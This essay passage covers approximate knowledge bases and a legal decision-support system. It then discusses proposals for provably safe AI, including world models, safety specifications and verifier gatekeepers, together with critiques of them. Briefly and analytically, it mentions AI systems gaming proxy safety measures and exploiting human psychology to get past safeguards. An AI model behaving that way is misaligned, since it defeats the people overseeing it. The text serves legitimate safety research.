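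Alglave and Cousot apply similar ideas to knowledge bases. If an app leaves out every rule that mentions something outside its scope, such as first-time passport applications, it may lose conclusions but can't gain any. If it merges claims, it may gain conclusions, as when an unchecked picture became usable. An app that does both can end up with rules that are neither a lower nor an upper bound on the exact knowledge base, so whether the app derives a conclusion doesn't establish whether the exact knowledge base would.

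In 1991 Bart Selman and Henry Kautz used approximation to make reasoning faster. They started with a theory in propositional logic, where it can take a very long time to find out whether a conclusion follows. They approximated it with Horn theories, whose rules never have "or" in the conclusion, because programs can check those quickly. Here is a small example in ordinary logic:

```
Exact theory:        PermitA ∨ PermitB
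                     PermitA  →  MayTrade
                     PermitB  →  MayTrade

Weaker theory:       MayTrade
Stronger theory 1:   PermitA ∧ MayTrade
Stronger theory 2:   PermitB ∧ MayTrade
```

The exact theory implies everything that the weaker theory does, so it implies that the shop may trade. Each stronger theory implies everything that the exact theory does. The second stronger theory doesn't imply that the shop has permit A, so the exact theory doesn't either. A program with only the first stronger theory couldn't determine this, and would have to return no answer or go back to the exact theory.

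(Selman and Kautz call the stronger theory the lower bound, because it is true in fewer situations. Alglave and Cousot's lower base derives fewer conclusions, so it corresponds to the weaker theory.)

Finding the best approximations can take a long time, and the best weaker theory can be exponentially longer than the original. Selman and Kautz proposed finding the approximations once, in advance, to save time on every later question.

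| Method | The exact thing it approximates | What it guarantees | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper bases | A knowledge base that nobody may be able to write | A status that passes its test is correct | Claims on which the two bounds leave room for more than one status |
| Abstract interpretation | Everything a program can do | No warning means no error of the types checked | Whether a particular warning is real |
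| Horn approximation | A written theory that takes too long to use | A "yes" from the weaker theory and a "no" from the stronger one are correct | Conclusions that the stronger theory implies and the weaker one doesn't |

### A legal system that can return "indecisive"

A program that people use for real decisions needs a way to handle cases it can't settle. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for police forces that want to process or share personal data. An officer describes the situation in a form, and the system checks that description against rules from the EU's Law Enforcement Directive. It can report that the action is obligatory, prohibited, permitted or optional, and it cites the articles behind the answer. It can also report that its reasoning is "indecisive" or "contradictory".

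Article 10 of the directive covers sensitive data, such as data about someone's health or political opinions. It allows processing only if the processing is strictly necessary, there are safeguards, and one of three further conditions holds, such as protecting someone's vital interests. The system first checks whether the article applies to the situation, then whether the situation meets its conditions.

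The result is "indecisive" if at least one article applies but the situation doesn't meet the conditions of any rule. The system then checks how closely the situation meets the conditions of each applicable article. Starting with the closest matches, it prompts the officer for more information about the conditions that failed. If the officer can't add anything, the case stays undecided. If no article applies, the system reports that the situation is outside the regulations it covers.

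The result is "contradictory" if, for example, one satisfied rule permits the action and another prohibits it. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues think this will usually mean an encoder made a mistake or left out an exception. The system shows the officer the conflicting rules, and the officer chooses which should prevail. The system then applies that choice as a temporary rule and sends it to an expert for approval. This seems risky, because an officer who wants to share the data can choose the rule that allows it.

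The system can also give a definite answer when it should ask for more information. Because Article 10 allows processing "only" under its conditions, the encoders added a default rule that prohibits processing sensitive data. An exception cancels the default when the conditions are met. Suppose the officer doesn't say whether the processing is strictly necessary. As Bouche-Pillon and colleagues present the rules, the default applies and nothing cancels it, so the system would report a prohibition without asking for the missing fact. Refusing is a cautious choice for police data, but "prohibited" is the wrong description when the facts are missing.

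### Who justifies the bounds?

An abstract interpretation approximates a program's formal semantics, so a mathematician can prove that the approximation covers those semantics. Selman and Kautz could likewise compare their approximations with the theory they started from. No exact knowledge base has been written for the law, so there is nothing to compare the bounds with. Alglave and Cousot leave whoever applies their theorem to justify the bounds. This is the main objection to using the theorem in a disputed domain, because a lawyer who disputes what the law is may also dispute whether the bounds enclose it.

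People agree on clear cases more easily than on definitions. All four encodings of "vehicle" discussed earlier banned the car, although they gave different results for the bicycle. The lower base needs only the conclusions, so people can accept them for different reasons.

EU law allows courts to act on clear cases without anyone having defined every term in the treaties. A national court whose decisions can't be appealed must normally refer questions about the meaning of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice allowed an exception when the correct answer leaves no room for reasonable doubt. The national court must also be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the courts of other member states and to the Court of Justice.

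Courts can disagree about what is clear, though. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice found that France had broken EU law because its highest administrative court had decided a tax question without referring it there. The French court had evidently thought the answer was clear enough, but the Court of Justice held that it was not.

Agreement on clear cases doesn't help when people dispute the central cases. Dana's company and her union each think her status is obvious, so neither view can honestly go in the lower base. The bounds correctly leave the question unresolved, but the payroll department still has to decide how to pay her.

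The two bounds can also agree on a wrong conclusion because everyone has overlooked something. Before Fuller thought of his war memorial, both bounds would have included a ban on the truck, so the ban would have counted as settled. The mistake is in the upper base, which has to include every conclusion that the exact base might support. Reviewers can object to particular entries in a lower base, but they have no way to review arguments that nobody has thought of.

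An encoder who learns of a new argument can safely add its conclusions to the upper base, because doing so can't make an unresolved claim look settled, though it may make a settled claim unresolved. But if the encoder admitted every argument, even the car would eventually become unresolved. The encoder therefore has to choose which arguments count, which is as hard as choosing which definitions are admissible.

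An institution can count only readings that a judge has accepted, including in a dissent. This makes the bounds easier to audit, but the accepted readings may not include the right one.

### Proofs that an AI system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals for proving that an AI system is safe before anyone relies on it. Each proposal has a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

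Nobody can write an exact model of the world or an exact definition of harm, so Dalrymple and colleagues rely on approximations. They want the world model to be "conservatively overapproximated" where possible, meaning that it should include everything that could happen and perhaps more. They also discuss conservative specifications, which are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. If both work as intended, they form a chain in which each set contains the one before it:

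```
what can really happen
   ⊆  what the world model allows
   ⊆  what the specification allows
   ⊆  what is really safe
```

The verifier proves the middle step. People have to justify the first and last steps in some other way, just as they have to justify the bounds of a knowledge base.

In a related result, Alglave and Cousot prove that a guard that can't observe everything should allow an action only if the action is acceptable in every possible world that matches its observations. If the passport app can't detect edits, for example, it can't distinguish a checked draft from one the user has since changed, so it has to refuse both. Adding possible worlds to the world model can only make the guard refuse more often, so including too many is safe but makes the system less useful.

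The specification is harder. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, because people sometimes disagree about whether someone has been harmed. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may also depend on many facts about the person who receives it. Developers often replace such terms with something easier to measure, but a measure that usually correlates with safety isn't a conservative bound on it. In rare cases, behaviour may score well on the measure but be unsafe, and an AI system that optimises for the measure may find those cases. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

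### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification won't produce strong guarantees about the physical world in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in part of the landing system, but this couldn't guarantee a successful landing, because a broken transistor could still have caused a failure. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software problems account for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

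Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA synthesis machine safe. He thinks precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and an entire human body, perhaps over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that modelling biology this way would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

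Dickson's objection to an exact model of harm is strong, but a guarantee doesn't always need such a model. A machine that makes only sequences already known to be harmless would be safe without any simulation, but useless for much research. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is much more practical. But a list of known pathogens covers only part of what is harmful, so the proof wouldn't rule out a new virus. The objection therefore still applies to anyone who wants a machine that is useful for new research and provably unable to make anything dangerous.

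Even a correct proof applies only to the machine it describes. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that their machine has the circuits described in the proof and no hidden back door. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. Such hardware could protect a machine after someone has inspected it, but a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer that runs it.

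### The proponents' answers

Dickson says the proponents seek failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe, replying to his essay, objects that a safety specification can include probabilities, so the aim may be to limit the risk rather than eliminate it. This is a fair correction for Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, but Dickson was also criticising an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that made stronger claims.

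The model still has to be justified when a guarantee is probabilistic. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that provably meets its specification for n steps according to its model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, so someone has to estimate ε from evidence about the world.

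Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate models of the world must be possible. But people might still be unable to obtain such a model in time or understand it. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, and can adjust it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong.

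Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then check the assumptions for mistakes and monitor whether they still hold. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest software that checks whether conditions still match the model and switches to a backup system if they don't.

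Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, answered several critics in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A commenter on her response called it "risible" to think that useful overapproximations are feasible, and added that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second point seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on conditions that the monitoring checks.

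Ammann's post presents the approach as a way to use AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues model people by listing ways a person might behave and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. If the list includes everything someone might do after reading a very persuasive message, hardly any message would pass. If it leaves something out, the proof may fail when an AI exploits human psychology, which is the situation it was meant to cover.

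Developers could avoid this by limiting such a system to outputs that a program can check, such as mathematical proofs or code. The commenter anticipates this proposal and asks how much economically valuable work it would cover. It would cover more now than in 2024, since AI models have become much better at writing programs and proving them correct. However, Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and he expected the harder problems to be in writing the model and the specification.

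Dalrymple set up Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to develop these ideas. It began in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that uses world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do. In early 2025, a defender of the approach pointed out that several of its researchers were deliberately doing conceptual work first and planned to use later advances in autoformalisation and AI-written code.

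Those advances help most with software, where the specification is easiest to justify. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is translating a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many common security flaws. The specification is largely that the new program must behave like the old one, so nobody has to define harm. The world model describes which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do, but even this model can be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of hardware that the proofs had assumed would work correctly.
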